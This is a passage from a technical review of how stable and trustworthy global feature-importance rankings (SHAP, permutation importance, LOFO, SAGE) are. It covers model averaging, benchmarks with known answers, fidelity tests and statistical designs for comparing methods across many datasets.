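Some training procedures are deterministic, so changing the seed doesn't change the ranking. In the paper, XGBoost models trained on all the rows and columns, with no random subsampling, gave identical rankings across 50 seeds. This doesn't make the ranking more trustworthy, because a small change in the training data can still reorder it, and an analyst who changes only the seed wouldn't see that. With a fixed seed and a different 80% of the rows for each model, the paper found 45 unstable pairs, compared with 67 when the rows were fixed and subsampling was used.

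### Averaging the explanations

The paper's remedy, DASH, is to train at least 25 models with different seeds, compute mean absolute SHAP for each and average the scores. If the models are independent, the variance of the average is inversely proportional to their number. In one simulation with correlated features, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%.

The number of models needed depends on how close the two features are. For a 5% chance of getting their order wrong, the paper gives

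M = 2.71 × (σ / Δ)²

where Δ is the difference between their average scores and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For worst perimeter and worst area in the breast-cancer data, Δ is only 0.15 of σ, so the formula requires about 120.

In the experiment on that pair, the flip rate appeared to fall faster, from 45% with one model to 30% with 25 and zero with 50. But the zero is not evidence that 50 models are enough, because the experiment had only 50 models in total, so every average of 50 used the same ones and had to give the same order.

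If two features are truly equal in importance, training more models won't settle their order, and the analyst should report a tie. Averaging won't reveal the tie, because the two averages will almost always differ slightly. The paper therefore tests each pair and treats the order as unreliable if the difference between their averages is less than 1.96 standard errors.

The models also have to differ. The paper's short code example changes only XGBoost's seed. XGBoost uses every row and column by default, so the code would average 25 copies of the same model.

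### Averaging the models instead

Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, recommend the opposite order, averaging the models' predictions to form an ensemble and then computing importance once for the ensemble. Their reason is excess risk, the amount by which a model's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible model.

A LOFO score is the difference between two models' losses, and each loss includes that model's excess risk, so the error in the score is roughly

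LOFO error ≈ excess risk without the feature − excess risk with it

plus noise from the finite number of test rows. Suppose the best possible losses are 1.20 without income and 1.00 with it, so the true score is 0.20. The trained models have excess risks of 0.20 and 0.30, perhaps because the larger model overfits more. The measured losses are then 1.40 and 1.30, and the score is 0.10. Averaging the scores of 100 such models gives a very stable 0.10, which is still half the correct value.

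An ensemble predicts better than its members do on average, so it reduces the excess risk itself. If B models have errors that come only from training variation, and their predictions have a correlation of ρ, Paillard and colleagues show that the ensemble's LOFO error is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

times the error from averaging separate scores. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.55. The error in the example would shrink from 0.10 to 0.055, and the score would rise to 0.145. Errors that all the models share would remain.

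Permutation importance uses the same model before and after the shuffle, so most of the excess risk cancels out. SAGE benefits in a similar way when it compares predictions made with different sets of features.

The experiments support this. On three simulated problems with 20 features, explaining the ensemble gave more accurate LOFO and SAGE scores than averaging its members' scores, and the rankings agreed better across data splits. The ensemble's permutation importance scores were barely more accurate, even though the ensemble predicted much better.

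Paillard and colleagues also used gene data from 572 breast-cancer patients. They kept 10 genes with a known link to the cancer subtypes and scrambled 40 others so that they carried no information. LOFO found the 10 genes sooner when it was applied to an ensemble of ten models. This tests how well LOFO separates useful features from useless ones more than how well it ranks the useful ones.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different scores and goals. DASH estimates the average SHAP ranking that a training procedure produces. Paillard and colleagues aim to estimate the importance that features would have in the best possible model, and they don't analyse mean absolute SHAP.

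For SHAP, the choice often makes little difference. If an ensemble averages the same output that SHAP explains, its SHAP value for a row is the average of its members' values. The two approaches can differ only when the analyst takes absolute values. If income has a SHAP value of +1 in one model and −1 in another, averaging their absolute values gives 1, while the ensemble's value is 0. If the models agree on the direction of every effect, both approaches give the same score. Poiret and colleagues compared the two in 2023 and found similar results on four of their five datasets, but couldn't say which was better.

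Neither approach describes a single model that a bank has already deployed. If that model relies on income more than debt-to-income ratio, an average over 25 other models may still show the two features tied. The deployed model's own ranking is the better guide to its current decisions, although the average better indicates what retraining would produce. A bank that deploys the ensemble avoids this conflict because it explains the same model it uses.

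## Can a benchmark show which ranking is right?

A benchmark can show that a ranking is wrong for a stated purpose, but not that it is right in general. Researchers have three main ways to score a ranking without relying on other rankings: compare it with a known answer, remove features and measure how the predictions change, or run small tests with an expected result. Each requires a decision about what importance means, and that decision often determines which importance method scores best.

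### Known answers from simulated data

Researchers who generate their own data know the formula behind the labels, but the formula doesn't come with a ranking. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* gives an example in which the label is the product of two independent features, Z and W, plus noise. A third feature, Q, is correlated with Z but doesn't appear in the formula. The paper defines importance in four ways. If the correlation is 0.9 and all the features have variance 1, the correct scores are:

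| Definition of importance | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The formula needs the feature (1 = yes) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| What the feature predicts by itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| What it adds to all the others (LOFO's target) | 0.19 | 1 | 0 |
| Its Shapley share (conditional SAGE's target) | 0.230 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

A benchmark that counts any credit to Q as an error would penalize SAGE for estimating its own target perfectly.

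The paper therefore scores each method only against its own target. It covers 48 combinations of sample size, number of features, correlation and type of formula, with 50 simulated datasets each. With boosted trees, LOFO's average Spearman correlation with its target was 0.74–0.78 for nonlinear formulas and 0.65–0.71 for formulas made only of interactions. SAGE reached 0.79–0.82 for nonlinear formulas, but the paper tested it only with 10 features, so the higher figure doesn't show that SAGE is better.

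These scores also depend on the model. When the formula contained only interactions, LOFO's top features included about 80% of the formula's features with a boosted tree or a tabular foundation model, but 37% with a penalized linear model, which can't represent interactions. The LOFO procedure was the same, so the low score reflects the linear model's failure to learn the formula. This fits the finding by Paillard and colleagues that a model's excess risk carries over into its importance scores.

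In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) kept the scores fixed and changed the definition of an irrelevant feature. They simulated ten kinds of data, each with 6 structured features and 12 noise features, and measured how much of each method's total importance went to irrelevant features. For most methods they used the true formula as the model, which removes errors introduced by training.

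In one of their datasets, the features came in highly correlated pairs and the formula used both members of each pair. Permutation importance gave both members high scores. These scores are correct if every feature in the formula counts as relevant, but wrong if a relevant feature must add information that the others lack. LOFO did badly even under the first definition, because it gave all the paired features such low scores that they were hard to tell from noise.

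Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't benchmark methods with different targets against each other. That seems too strict when the user's question is fixed. A bank that wants to know which features its model uses can fairly test LOFO on that question, and a poor result is a good reason to choose another method. But that result doesn't show how well LOFO answers other questions.

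The formula behind the data may also differ from what the model learned. Ayad and colleagues trained a random forest on data in which the label depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds. The two features have identical roles, so each accounts for half of the importance in the formula. The forest was only 85% accurate, and its importance scores were 0.69 and 0.31. An equal split would match the formula but might describe this forest badly.

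The known answers in some benchmarks are partly invented. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) used simulated datasets whose creators had published only the order of the features' importance. To test the sizes of the scores as well, it assigned the features values that fit the order, such as 4, 2, 1 and 0. Many other values would also have fit, so only the results about order are based on the published answer.

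A more modest approach is to judge a method against the ranking it would produce with unlimited data and computation. *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* (2025) notes that each importance measure may define its own ground truth in this way. Such a test can show that KernelSHAP needs more samples, but not that SHAP was the right method to use.

### Known answers from models we can read

For some neural networks, we can see exactly how the model computes each prediction. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so all rows that activate the same neurons share one linear formula.

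In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) developed RENTT, an algorithm that converts such a network into an equivalent decision tree. The tree's branches determine which piece a row belongs to, and each leaf contains the coefficients for one piece. To get global importances, they multiply each coefficient by the row's feature value, take the absolute value, average over the rows in each piece, then average over the pieces. They call the result the ground truth.

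They compared it with SAGE and with Shapley effects, which share out the variance of the model's predictions without using labels. Their measure of rank agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 when there is no systematic agreement. SAGE and Shapley effects agreed almost perfectly with each other on all eight datasets, with alphas of at least 0.96. Their agreement with RENTT varied much more:

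| Dataset | Shapley effects and RENTT | SAGE and RENTT |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated linear function | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Diabetes (classification) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes (regression) | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Wine quality | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Iris | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| California housing | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Car evaluation | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Forest cover type | −0.41 | −0.44 |

Monke and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods fail to reproduce known explanations, but their simplest example suggests that the methods measure something different. The first two features of the linear function have coefficients of 4 and 1, and their Shapley effects were 0.057 and 0.0034, a ratio of about 17 to 1. The paper treats this as a distortion of the true 4 to 1. But Shapley effects measure how much each feature contributes to the output's variance, and that contribution is proportional to the square of the coefficient.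 If the features are independent and vary equally, the correct ratio is therefore 16 to 1, so the method seems to have estimated Shapley effects well.

RENTT's coefficients are exact, but turning them into a global ranking involves choices that other researchers might reject. One is to multiply each coefficient by the feature's value, which makes the score depend on where zero is on the feature's scale. Suppose two features both have a coefficient of 1. The first is almost always between 0.9 and 1, and the second is 0 for half the rows and 1 for the rest. RENTT scores them about 0.95 and 0.5. Mean absolute SHAP measures distance from the average, so it scores them about 0.03 and 0.5. This reverses the order and ranks first the feature that does far more to distinguish one row from another.

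RENTT's global score also gives every piece of the network equal weight, so a piece with one row of data counts as much as a piece with a thousand. This could matter most for the forest cover data, which needed the largest network. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that importance has several meanings and that their comparison may favour one of them.

The comparison with local methods has a similar problem. SHAP measures contributions from the average prediction, while RENTT measures them from the intercept of the local linear formula. Once the researchers allowed for this difference, SHAP and a related method, BreakDown, matched the expected pattern for a simulated absolute-value function. The main error figures, which range from about 1,700% to 10,400% on classification tasks, don't correct for it, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to a mistake by SHAP.

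The equivalent tree also allows a test that doesn't depend on a definition of importance. The network and the tree give the same outputs, so a model-agnostic method should give them the same scores, apart from sampling noise. For SAGE and Shapley effects, the two models' scores differed by 3–18% on most datasets, but by 141% and 321% on the forest cover data. Either the estimates there hadn't converged or the two models' outputs didn't match, so the negative correlations for that dataset are weak evidence against either method.

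### Finding the right features

Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, used a simpler known answer, the set of features that the simulated labels depend on. They took as many top-ranked features as there were relevant ones and repeated this on 100 resamples of each of four datasets. They expected success to depend on the number of cases in the smaller class divided by the number of features. If 1,000 borrowers defaulted, more than 1,000 repaid, and the bank recorded 10 features, this ratio is 100.

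With XGBoost models and 100 cases per feature, each method found all six relevant features only occasionally at best. At 200 cases per feature, SAGE and Shapley effects found all six most of the time, but mean absolute SHAP rarely did. SAGE and Shapley effects also selected more consistent sets of features across resamples, with stability scores of 0.81 and 0.83, versus 0.69 for SHAP.

With logistic regression, SAGE and Shapley effects did poorly at 5 cases per feature and better at 18. But the right set was easier to find in the dataset with 18 cases per feature, because it had only 14 features to choose from, compared with 53 in the other. For XGBoost, the number of cases rose because the classes became more balanced, and the balance itself could have helped. So neither 18 nor 200 is a safe threshold for other data. Sarpong and Commey also cite counterexamples showing that the conditions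 that define Shapley values don't guarantee a good set of features.

Wallsberger and colleagues also measured the models' predictive performance. All three XGBoost selections had an average AUC of 1.0 on test data, even though the SHAP selection usually missed at least one relevant feature. Comparing the rankings by predictive performance alone would therefore have shown no difference between them.

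### Fidelity tests

Real datasets have no known correct ranking, so many benchmarks use fidelity tests instead. You remove the top-ranked features and measure how much the predictions or the error change, or you keep only those features and measure how much performance remains. To remove features, you can keep the trained model and shuffle their values or replace them with fixed ones, or you can retrain the model without them, which is called remove-and-retrain (ROAR).

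The earlier correlation example, y = 1.0x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.8x₃ + noise, shows how much these choices matter. SHAP and permutation importance rank the features x₁, x₂, x₃, while LOFO ranks them x₃, x₁, x₂. The table gives the rise in squared error for each test. A larger rise is better when we remove the top features, and a smaller one is better when we keep only them.

| Test | SHAP and permutation order | LOFO order | Better order |
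|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the top feature | 2.00 | 1.28 | SHAP and permutation |
| Shuffle the top two together | 6.86 | 3.28 | SHAP and permutation |
| Remove the top feature and retrain | 0.19 | 0.64 | LOFO |
| Remove the top two and retrain | 3.43 | 0.83 | SHAP and permutation |
| Keep only the top feature and retrain | 0.79 | 3.43 | SHAP and permutation |
| Keep the top two and retrain | 0.64 | 0.15 | LOFO |

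Some of these results are circular and only confirm that each method computes what it is defined to compute. Permutation importance is calculated by shuffling one feature and measuring the error, so no other ranking can beat it on a test that does the same. Similarly, no ranking can beat LOFO when we remove one feature and retrain, or when we keep two of the three features, which also means removing one.

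Removing two features and retraining is a more informative test, because neither method was designed to do well on it. LOFO does much worse than the other method, even though LOFO also removes features and retrains, because its scores don't show that x₁ and x₂ can replace each other.

Different rankings can also get nearly the same score. If a method ranks x₂ above x₁, keeping only the top feature raises the error by 0.83 instead of 0.79, and removing the top two gives the same result in either order. On a real dataset, noise could easily hide the difference, so the test would give little evidence about which feature should come first.

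Another drawback of retraining is that it changes the model, which can itself affect the evaluation, as Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2022) point out in *Compare-xAI*. Without retraining, the test applies to the deployed model, but the rows may be unrealistic, especially after several features are removed.

Benchmarks with known answers can also be circular. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) derives its reference importances from each feature's marginal contribution to the model's output. Methods that calculate something similar will tend to do well on such a benchmark.

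### Large evaluations of explanations

The two largest evaluations considered here test the fidelity of local explanations. Good results for SHAP in either evaluation are only indirect evidence about a global SHAP ranking, which also depends on how the analyst averages the local values.

*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024) evaluated explanations on about 50 tabular datasets, using 1,000 rows from each test set and averaging over five random seeds. It applied six explanation methods to neural networks and three of them to XGBoost models. Six of its nine metrics measure faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches the model's behaviour. The other three measure how stable and how simple the explanation is.

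For neural networks, a sampling estimator of SHAP values came first on more than 59% of the datasets on four of the faithfulness metrics, and no other method came first on more than 12%. But on infidelity, another faithfulness metric, saliency came first most often. Saliency uses the gradient of the output. On a dataset of diamond prices, it had the best infidelity score but by far the lowest faithfulness correlation (0.30, compared with 0.88 for SHAP). Its lead on infidelity was within the variation between seeds.

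SHAP's advantage may also be partly circular. Sithakoul and colleagues remove features by setting them to zero, and Captum, the library that supplied the SHAP estimators, does the same by default. Zero may not be neutral either, because they rescaled the features with a quantile transformer, whose default output in scikit-learn runs from 0 to 1. If they used that default, "removing" income gives the applicant the lowest income in the data. They say the effect of using zero needs more research. They did compare real explanations with random ones, which is a useful check that a metric responds to the explanation at all.

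Klein, Lüth and colleagues examined the metrics themselves in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics to images and three-dimensional data. On images, the Guided Backprop method came first on two of the eleven faithfulness metrics and last on another.

To see how common such conflicts are, they compared how much each method's rank varied across metrics with how much random ranks vary. For faithfulness on images, the ranks varied significantly less than random ones in only 44% of cases. The other 56% may include weak agreement that eleven ranks are too few to detect. Still, a researcher who uses one or two metrics could easily get a different winner by choosing different ones.

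Klein and colleagues list 18 earlier studies. None used more than four distinct metrics, and two relied on visual judgement alone. The studies reached contradictory verdicts on some methods. All 18 left out Expected Gradients, the method that ranked most consistently near the top for faithfulness and stability in LATEC.

Agreement between metrics doesn't prove quality either. The three complexity metrics almost always agreed, but Klein and colleagues distrust them because they treat every pixel separately and rate some maps with one clear highlighted region as more complex than maps with scattered dots. The methods' ranks also changed with the type of data. KernelSHAP's average rank for faithfulness was 14.3 out of 17 on images and 7.0 out of 14 on point clouds, so neither figure is a good guide to its performance on tabular data.

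### Functional tests

Compare-xAI uses tests modeled on software tests, each consisting of a small dataset, a model and a result that any good explanation should produce. For example, two tests use the fever and cough models described earlier. The features should get equal importance in the original model, and cough should rank first in the variant. The tests check for patterns like these instead of exact values, so the same test works for methods with different scales.

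The 2022 version has 22 tests for at least 16 methods. Belaid and colleagues run each test once with default settings, because they think that is how most people use the software. A method scores between 0 and 1 on each test. The benchmark averages these scores within five categories (fidelity, fragility, stability, simplicity and stress), then averages the category scores into one overall score.

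Some benchmark designers try to include only tests with undisputed answers, but some answers depend on how a method removes features. One test requires an unused feature to get zero importance, which favours marginal removal. Another uses a model that relies on race for realistic rows and ignores it for unrealistic ones. Race should rank first in this test, which favours conditional removal because that approach creates fewer unrealistic rows. A method's total score therefore depends partly on how many tests of each kind a benchmark includes.

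The overall scores are also unreliable. The race test is the only test in the fragility category, and a generator of random explanations scored 50% on it, while KernelSHAP and SAGE scored 11%. LIME scored zero, yet it has the highest overall score in the published table, 82.0, which matches the average of its other four categories. Including the zero lowers the average to 65.6, well below KernelSHAP's 79.3. Under the published scoring, LIME's overall score would have fallen to 67.8 if it had scored 11% on the race test, as KernelSHAP did.

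Compare-xAI provides little evidence about the three methods. It doesn't list LOFO, and the method it calls "permutation" measures changes in predictions without using labels, so it isn't permutation importance in the usual sense. Its results for individual tests are more useful than its totals because they show which kind of model or data caused a method to fail.

### What can each kind of test rule out?

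Simulated data can rule out a method that fails to recover its own target when the model has learned the formula well. The 2026 studies make this possible for global rankings, but they don't cover mean absolute SHAP, and none of the studies here scores SHAP, permutation importance and LOFO against the same known answer. A method that succeeds on simulated data may still fail on the bank's loans, which may have correlations and interactions that the simulation left out.

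A fidelity test can rule out a ranking that does no better than a random order at finding the features a model depends on. If two rankings both pass, the test can show which is better only for a specific use, such as keeping five features and retraining. It can't show that the better-scoring ranking describes the model better in any other sense.

A single failed functional test disproves the claim that a method always has a certain property, such as giving unused features an importance of zero. Passing shows only that the method worked on that model and dataset, which often has just two or three features. A bank could still learn a lot from a test designed around its own concern. For example, it could train a model known to rely on branch location and check whether each method ranks branch location near the top.

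## How should a fair comparison across many datasets be designed?

The study of six tools on 41 datasets reported near-zero correlations that could come from different definitions of importance, correlated features, noise or a fault in the code. The published results can't separate these causes. A better design would let researchers test each one.

### Decide which methods should agree

Researchers should first write down the quantity each method estimates, including whether it describes one fixed model or the algorithm that trained it. They should then predict which pairs of methods will agree before computing any rankings.

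| Pair | Expected agreement | Likely cause of a low correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two packages' permutation importance, with the same model, rows and loss | Almost perfect | A fault in the code, or too few shuffles |
| Two SHAP estimators, with the same output and background rows | Almost perfect | Too few samples |
| Conditional permutation and LOFO under squared error | High if the model is close to the best possible | A weak model, a poor conditional sampler or retraining noise |
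| Permutation importance and LOFO | Lower when features are correlated | Often just the difference in estimands |
| Permutation importance and mean absolute SHAP | Lower when features interact | Often just the difference in estimands |

The first two pairs are controls. If the six-tool study had included a second implementation of permutation importance, a near-zero correlation between the two versions would have exposed a coding fault. A random ranking is also a useful control, since its correlation with any method should average zero.

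### Choose datasets by a rule and count their sources

Ribeiro and colleagues chose the most-used datasets on OpenML. Popularity is a poor sampling rule because it favours old teaching examples and datasets that come in series. Their 41 datasets include nine from one family of software-defect data and three versions of the artificial monks problem. Counting each of these two groups once leaves at most 31 separate sources.

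Curated suites are a better starting point. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51, which are available as OpenML suite 457. Only 9 of the 72 datasets in OpenML-CC18, an older and widely used suite, met its criteria. Going by the names, only five of the 41 datasets in the six-tool study are in TabArena: blood transfusion, customer churn, German credit, diabetes and QSAR biodegradation.

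TabArena has ten rules for selecting datasets. Among other things, a dataset must come from a real prediction task, have between 500 and 250,000 training rows, and not duplicate another dataset in the suite. The rules also exclude data that has been irreversibly transformed in a way that leaks information, for example with principal component analysis. This exclusion is especially useful for comparing rankings, because principal components are uncorrelated and would hide the effect of correlated features, which is one of the main causes of disagreement.

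TabArena includes only datasets for which a random split into training and test rows is appropriate. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduces BeyondArena, a newer suite that kept 142 of 1,128 datasets and also covers data needing other splits. Suppose a medical dataset covers several hospitals and the model will be used in new ones. A random split puts rows from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so permutation importance and LOFO could give a high score to a feature that only identifies the hospital. Putting all of a hospital's rows in either the training set or the test set prevents this.

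TabArena includes the Pima diabetes data, a standard example in this field. BeyondArena excludes it on the ethical ground that the people who supplied or created the data asked researchers not to use it for machine learning.

Larger collections exist, such as the 3,030 datasets in *OmniTabBench* (2026), but more datasets help only if they are different. *ScoringBench* (2026) treats two datasets as duplicates if one name contains the other or the names are at least 85% similar. This rule would catch the monks problems but miss the software-defect family, because names like "pc1" and "kc3" are too short and too different. It could also wrongly match "housing" with "miami_housing". BeyondArena concluded that the only way to identify duplicates was to trace each dataset to its original source. Datasets from different sources can still be related, so it makes sense for a ranking study to record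 each dataset's family as well.

The datasets for each type of task should also cover a range of feature counts. TabArena does this poorly, as a tally from its published list shows. The feature counts below exclude the label column, which the list includes.

| Number of features | Regression datasets | Classification datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 4–9 | 9 | 6 |
| 10–19 | 2 | 10 |
| 20–49 | 0 | 12 |
| 50–212 | 1 | 8 |
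| More than 1,000 | 1 | 2 |

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues found more agreement on regression tasks than on classification tasks. A study of all 51 TabArena datasets couldn't test this difference fairly, because most of its regression datasets have fewer than 10 features. A fair test would require adding regression datasets with more features.

The datasets should also vary in how strongly their features are correlated. You can measure this by how well the other features predict each one. This is more informative than the average correlation between pairs, because LOFO's score depends on the part of a feature that the others can't predict.

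### Train models worth explaining

Results from one type of model may not apply to another, so a comparison should include several types. A regularised linear model, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network would cover the main families. Tabular foundation models are a reasonable fifth choice for small datasets, but *Beyond IID* found that their relative accuracy fell sharply above about 100,000 training rows.

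The models also need tuning, since few people would deploy an untuned model if a tuned one were much better. Tuning improved all eight conventional algorithms in BeyondArena. It cut the average error of LightGBM, a boosted-tree library, from 0.343 to 0.195 on a scale where 0 is the best result on a dataset and 1 is the worst.

An accuracy floor excludes models that learned too little to explain. One possible rule requires at least 90% of the best model's improvement over a constant prediction. If the constant prediction has a loss of 0.50 and the best model 0.40, a model needs a loss of 0.41 or lower to pass. Researchers should apply the rule using validation rows and before computing any rankings, so that they can't drop a model because its rankings are inconvenient. They should also report how many models fail, because the results apply only to the models that pass.

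LOFO retrains the model without each feature, and settings tuned for all the features may suit the smaller set less well, which would inflate the LOFO scores. Retuning every reduced model solves this but takes a lot of computation. TabArena's protocol tries 201 settings with eight training runs each, so retuning for LOFO on a dataset with 20 features would take 32,160 runs for each train-test split. A faster option is to keep the original settings and check on a few small datasets whether retuning changes the ranking.

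If the original model is an ensemble, the reduced model must be one too. TabArena averages the predictions of eight models for most algorithms. Comparing that average with a single reduced model would make every feature look more important, because the reduced model also loses the benefit of averaging.

It also helps to retrain the full model with a new random seed and record how much the loss changes. This shows how large a LOFO score could be for a feature that doesn't matter.

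The last decision is whether to compare rankings for one model or for a training procedure. For one model, researchers should compute SHAP and permutation importance on that same model. LOFO retrains the model without each feature, so it doesn't measure how the original model uses that feature. For a training procedure, researchers can train models on several splits of the data, compute all three scores on each split and average them. Otherwise, they might compare LOFO scores averaged over many models with SHAP scores from one unusual model.

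### Give every method the same inputs

Every method should use the same held-out rows, or differences between samples will look like differences between methods. TabArena makes this easier by publishing its splits. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) notes that the suite fixes them in advance, with up to 30 per dataset.

The loss also needs to be the same for all methods that use one, so relying on software defaults is risky. For example, DALEX uses 1 − AUC by default for binary classification, so comparing its scores with LOFO scores based on cross-entropy would mix a difference in loss with a difference in method.

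SHAP explains a model's output instead of its loss, so the study must state which output is explained. For boosted classifiers, SHAP software often explains log-odds unless the user asks for probabilities. With more than two classes, SHAP gives each feature a separate value for every class, and how researchers combine these values can affect the ranking. The simplest solution is to leave multiclass tasks out of the main analysis.

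Categorical features cause a less obvious problem. Suppose the bank records employment type as one feature with five categories, and the model turns it into five columns of zeros and ones. Shuffling one column at a time scores each category separately and can create an applicant with two employment types. It is better to treat this conversion as part of the model, so that each method removes the original feature. TreeSHAP has to use the tree's own inputs, but you can add up the five SHAP values in each row before taking the absolute value. If one column contributes +0.3, another −0.3 and the rest 0, the feature's total is 0, but taking absolute values first would give 0.6.

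Finally, the study should fix whether each method uses marginal or conditional removal. SHAP and SAGE should also draw their replacement values from the same background rows.

### Equal time or enough time?

KernelSHAP may need a thousand times as many predictions as permutation importance. For studying agreement, the better main analysis is to run each method until its scores settle, which will show whether the methods measure different things. Giving both the same computing time will make KernelSHAP's ranking noisier, but it will show what an analyst can expect in that time.

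A practical stopping rule is to run each method twice with independent random draws and keep adding draws to both runs until the method's self-agreement reaches, say, 0.95. This is stricter than waiting for a running average to stabilize. The order of some near-tied features may never settle, so the study also needs a maximum budget and a record of which methods exhausted it.

When methods are compared at equal compute, counting predictions and training runs is fairer than measuring seconds, because running time also depends on how well the software is written.

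### Count datasets, not correlations

Six tools form 15 pairs, so the 82 models in the six-tool study produced 1,230 correlations. These correlations are far from independent. Each dataset contributed 30 of them, from two models trained on the same rows. The pairs also share rankings, so one unusual SHAP ranking affects all five pairs that include SHAP.

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, explains that the sample size in a comparison across datasets is the number of datasets. Repeating the analysis on one dataset makes the result for that dataset more reliable but doesn't show how results vary from one dataset to another.

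Suppose any two correlations from the same dataset have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. With 30 correlations per dataset, the variance of the overall average is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5 times what it would be if they were independent. The average of the 1,230 values is then only as precise as an average of about 79 independent ones, and a confidence interval that ignores the dependence is about a quarter of the correct width.

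The simplest valid analysis is to average the correlations for each pair of methods within each dataset, then study how those averages vary across datasets. A confidence interval for the overall average can come from a bootstrap, which draws dataset families at random with replacement, keeps all the results from each family together, and recalculates the average thousands of times.

### The Friedman test

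The Friedman test is a standard way to compare several methods over many datasets. It applies when each method has a score of its own on every dataset, such as its result on a fidelity test. You rank the methods within each dataset and average each method's ranks. For N datasets and M methods, the test statistic is

S = 12N / [M(M + 1)] × Σ [R̄ⱼ − (M + 1)/2]²

where R̄ⱼ is the average rank of method j. If there is no difference between the methods, S approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom.

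Suppose SHAP, permutation importance and LOFO have average ranks of 1.6, 2.1 and 2.3 over 40 datasets. If they performed equally well, each would have an expected average rank of 2, so the Friedman statistic is S = 40 × (0.16 + 0.01 + 0.09) = 10.4. The p-value is about 0.006, which is good evidence of some difference between the methods.

Demšar recommends this test because it doesn't require scores from different datasets to be on the same scale, and one extreme result can't dominate it. But it ignores the size of the differences and assumes that the datasets are independent. A study with nine related software-defect datasets violates that assumption.

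The test also doesn't measure agreement. You could treat the 15 pairs of tools as the "methods" and their correlations as the scores, but a significant result would show only that some pairs agree more than others, not whether they agree well. The p-value would also be unreliable, because the test assumes that every order of the 15 pairs is equally likely by chance, which isn't true when pairs share tools.

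To find out which methods differ, researchers often follow up by comparing the methods' average ranks. Another problem arises here, which Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) show in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*: the result for two methods can depend on which other methods are in the study. In one of their examples, method A beats method B on ten datasets and loses by the same amount on ten others, so they perform equally overall. Adding three more methods changes the average ranks of A and B to 2 and 3.5, and the difference between them becomes statistically significant. With real classifiers on 54 datasets, the difference between one pair was significant in seven of the ten possible groups of four.

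This could easily happen in a comparison of ranking tools, where several packages compute versions of permutation importance. Benavoli and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test or the sign test instead, because both use only the results of the two methods being compared. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences between the two methods by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance.

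Testing many pairs produces false positives, so the p-values need a correction. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) covers methods for this. BeyondArena, a recent example of the whole procedure, ran a Friedman test on 27 model configurations, followed by Wilcoxon tests with a Holm correction, and found differences in 260 of the 351 pairs.

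### A multilevel model

A multilevel model can use all the correlations while allowing for the ways they are related. One version is

r = β(pair) + γ(model type) + u(dataset) + v(dataset, pair) + w(dataset, model type) + error

Here r is the correlation between two methods' rankings for one model. The β terms are the average agreement for each pair of methods, and the γ terms adjust for the type of model. The u term accounts for datasets on which all pairs agree more or less than usual. If the v terms vary a lot, the pairs that agree best differ from dataset to dataset. If the w terms vary a lot, agreement depends on the combination of dataset and model type.

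Two additions would make the statistical model more realistic. Its error variance should shrink as the number of features grows, to allow for chance agreement. It should also include a term for each method on each predictive model, shared by all the pairs that include that method, so that one unusual SHAP ranking doesn't count as several separate disagreements.

This is a lot to estimate from a few dozen datasets, and the model doesn't account for correlations being unable to exceed 1. The bootstrap is therefore safer for the main confidence intervals, while the multilevel model is useful for finding where the variation comes from.

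### Study dataset properties with simulations

Ribeiro and colleagues grouped real datasets by 15 properties and compared the groups. But these properties tend to occur together, so we can't tell which property caused a difference between groups.

*Beyond IID* shows, in a related problem, how other differences between datasets can distort a comparison. The best foundation model ranked about 3.8 places worse, out of 28, on datasets that needed a split by time. But 57% of those datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others. After a regression controlled for size and other properties, the difference fell to 0.2 places. Regression helped because the suite has 142 datasets. It would be much harder to separate so many properties with 40.

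In simulated data, researchers can change one property and keep the others fixed. Ayad and colleagues generated 24 datasets by combining two rules for the label, four levels of correlation and three levels of label noise. But for one rule without label noise, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 also raised the random forest's accuracy from 85% to 100%, so a change in the rankings could come from the correlation or from the better model. Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting the noise to keep accuracy roughly constant, or by computing the rankings for both the trained model and the true rule.

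Changing one property at a time also misses combined effects. Correlation might matter much more when features interact, so the design needs at least a few datasets that change both.

### A four-step check for disagreement

If two methods still disagree, the survey by Sarpong and Commey includes a short procedure for finding out why:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and define the features in the same way.
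2. Compare how they remove features, and which baseline or background data they use.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that has a larger budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks find no mismatch.

It was written for local explanations, so a global comparison should also check the rows, the loss, the trained model and how each method averages its scores.

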